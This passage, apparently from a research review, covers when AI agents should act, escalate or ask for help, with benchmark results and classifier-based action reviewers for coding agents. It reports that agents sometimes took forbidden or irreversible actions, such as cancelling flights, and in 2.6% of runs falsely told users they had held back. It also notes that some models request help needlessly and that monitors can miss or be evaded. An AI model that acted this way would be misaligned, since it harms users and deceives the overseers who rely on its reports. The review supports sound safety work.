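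The same arithmetic covers actions that can't be undone. If the next step has a 10% chance of an irreversible mistake as bad as a wrong answer, waiting adds 0.10 to the expected loss, more than the 0.075 the information was worth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a cruder practical rule, which is to escalate if the predicted chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it would exceed a spending limit. That rule needs no estimate of harm, but an agent that sends many emails would interrupt its user constantly, because sending an email is irreversible.

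#### Tests on real models

Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. A logistic regression estimated $b$ from running averages of the small model's token probabilities. At about 75% accuracy, stopping early used 30.2% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish and then sending its least confident answers to the larger one. With a threshold of 0.5, the early-stopping rule handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer.

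The saving in computation is probably smaller than 30%, because the measure counts tokens from both models equally and most of the tokens saved are from the smaller model. The test also used a constant threshold instead of the calculated schedule, though that may not matter much, since in the simulation a well-tuned constant reached 95.8% accuracy and the full calculation reached 96.0% with the same computation. More importantly, the steps were tokens of a program that nobody had run yet. The system could discard a half-written program without consequences, but an agent can't do the same with a half-finished bank transfer.

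Errors in $b$ matter more than the shape of the threshold. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the rule handed over fewer tasks because those tasks looked safe.

*LEASH* (2026) reports results for an agent that operates a computer. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters completed 37.4% of the tasks alone and 41.2% with an added manager component. Handing over to a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, when the agent was uncertain raised success to 67.9%, at a higher cost. Monitoring the task after the hand-over, with the option to intervene at checkpoints, raised it to 73.7% for little extra money. When Claude Opus worked from the start, it completed 51.6% of the tasks that triggered this second monitor and 74.5% of the other escalated tasks. Much of the benefit of monitoring after a hand-over therefore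 seems to come from tasks that are also hard for the stronger model.

### When reviewers are busy

All these rules treat the cost of a hand-over as fixed. If the expert is a person with a queue of cases, the cost depends on how many are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a holding cost for each waiting case. Its best rule defers when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of a review plus the expected rise in future costs from adding a case to the queue.

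Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, a review 0.05, and each waiting case 0.01 per round, and the reviewer finishes a case in half of all rounds. For the last case of the day, the formula gives an extra loss from queueing of 0.01 if nobody is waiting and 0.19 if nine cases are. The rule should therefore defer when the chance of error is above 6% if the queue is empty, or above 24% if it holds nine cases.

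Saketos and colleagues also drop the assumption that the developer has labelled cases beforehand. The rule learns during use how often the frozen model is right at each confidence level, and it receives correct answers only for the cases it defers, once the expert has reviewed them. A rule based on plain averages can therefore stop learning too early. If the first three reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the estimated accuracy is 100%, so the rule stops deferring those cases and gets no further evidence to correct the estimate. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses a lower confidence bound on the accuracy, so it keeps deferring until there are enough reviews to justify relying on the model. They prove that the extra loss from learning during use grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and only logarithmically when no confidence level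 is too close to the threshold.

In a test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions, a version of the deferral rule that ignored the expert's queue did just as well when the expert cleared every case before the next round. Once the expert fell behind, taking the queue into account was essential. However, the setup assumes that experts are always right, and its cases are separate questions rather than successive steps of one task.

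*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records for the information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose the answer is in the records with probability 0.6, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.21, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.14. The case for asking therefore gets stronger with each failure.

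When an agent should ask a person for help depends on its other work as well as its uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, because it can keep working while the person answers. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order, because the effect of answering one first depends on which others are waiting. Their policy calculates exactly how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, then combines the results. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The policy needs to know the search probabilities and assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

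### How well agents judge for themselves

The simplest arrangement has no separate deferral rule. The developer tells the agent to stop or ask when something is wrong, and relies on its judgement. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares such judgement with what is effectively Chow's threshold for a flawless expert. If a wrong action is five times as bad as an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, so an agent that is right 70% of the time and never escalates must be overestimating its accuracy.

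*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement in 17 models that acted through tools. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the agent should carry it out. The other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other, so the agent should refuse or ask. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't expect more than 25%.

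The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models carried out 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back on only 59.1% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini, but it was the only model that held back correctly (79.0%) more often than it acted correctly (76.5%). For a typical model, success on the sound task in a pair was, if anything, slightly associated with failure on the other task.

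Two findings are especially bad for anyone relying on the agent to prevent irreversible actions. Models held back no more often when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it only required a report (61.8%). Where the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received a tool result that revealed it. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, 2.6% of the total, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had held back, which would mislead a developer who checked only what the agent wrote.

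The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, though progress on this skill has been uneven. From one generation to the next, the share of unsound tasks on which the models held back rose by 13 percentage points for Claude and 22 for Gemini, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back. Liu and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, and three human checkers judged 2% to 6% of a sample of pairs to be badly designed.

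### The same tasks with a separate rule

AgentAbstain includes no separate rule, so its results don't show whether one would do better. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four tasks: medical diagnosis, questions about tables, planning household chores, and competition mathematics. In each, the agent first produces an answer and can then request help, such as test results, a database query, information from the resident, or a hint from a stronger model. Among cases where help would have improved the agent's output, they measured the share in which it went ahead alone, called the missed-support error.

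Their published figures allow a simple check on the models' own judgement of when to request help. A model that requested help at random would request it as often in cases where help was useful as it did overall, so the last two columns of the table would be equal.

| Model and task | Help would improve the output | Model requested help | Share of useful help it requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
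| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 16.8% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, household planning | 41.6% | 42.4% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 85.7% |

The model did no better than chance in the first three rows and better than chance in the last two. Even so, Gemini requested help on 65.4% of the mathematics problems, when only 4.2% of them would have benefited.

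The separate rule scores each case by how likely help is to improve the output, and requests help when the score is above a threshold. It also requests help at random for some cases below the threshold, because the usefulness of help can be observed only in cases that receive it. The threshold falls when one of these random requests turns out to have been useful, and rises slightly when a request for a case above the threshold turns out to have been useful. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this procedure steers the missed-support error towards any target the developer picks, however poor the score is, and a better score only reduces the number of requests.

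With the target set to each model's own error, a rule that learned its score from a numerical summary of the prompt requested help less often than the model itself on all 12 combinations of task and model. Using the model's stated confidence as the score gave inconsistent results, sometimes better than the model's own decisions and sometimes much worse.

This is the most direct comparison available, but it favours the separate rule in some respects. The rule learned from every request it made, while the model got no feedback on its earlier decisions. In the mathematics task, the prompt also told the model that asking was worthwhile if it had any doubt, which may explain some of the needless requests. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Each case involved only one decision about help, with no later steps that an early mistake could affect.

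### Separate reviewers for coding agents

Anthropic has published error rates for a separate rule in Claude Code, a coding agent that does take many steps. Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, checks everything else against written criteria for what to block. This approach doesn't need labels for when to defer, because the classifier judges whether the user authorised one particular action.

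The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If blocks were independent, the fast filter alone would have blocked at least one action in 99% of harmless tasks with 50 checked actions. With both stages, the figure is 18%, as shown in the earlier table. The miss rate is much less certain because it comes from 52 cases, which are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

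After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. The system interrupts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent, even a 2% rate per step would produce three in a row in only about 0.04% of 50-step tasks. The real figure must be higher because retries resemble each other, but the design still greatly reduces how often false alarms interrupt the user. It suits rules that can veto single actions, but not rules that detect a task going wrong in general, because those have no single action to veto.

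Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers. One permission prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. These limitations do less to explain the trend within sessions, where testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If that holds elsewhere, a deferral rule can't treat an expert's error rate as fixed, because each needless deferral makes the next review worse.

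OpenAI built a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, while a separate agent decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may act outside that area. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of the reviewer's quality. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic took that as a sign that many had stopped reading them.

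### The case for each

A developer can change and test a separate rule without changing the agent. When the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Developers can also measure the error rate of such a fixed rule with a READY-style test, and users can add their own prohibitions.

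A separate rule also doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its own actions. A model that judges itself is prone to repeat the error it is supposed to catch. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. When Anthropic included those explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

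A separate classifier has no access to the acting model's reasons for an action or the sources of its information. If the agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent got the name from a query or made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The acting model can also raise a problem before it acts, while a classifier that only checks actions can't do so until the agent attempts one. In 63% of AgentAbstain's pairs, the problem was visible in the request or the list of tools before the agent did anything, so a question at that point would have wasted no work.

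A developer can let the agent ask for help whenever it sees a reason to, and also give a separate rule the power to block the agent when it doesn't. The rule can use the agent's confidence as one of its inputs. When Kiyani and colleagues added confidence to their learned score, the rule needed fewer requests for help on mathematics with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions about tables, the same model's confidence was misleading, and the rule did better without it.
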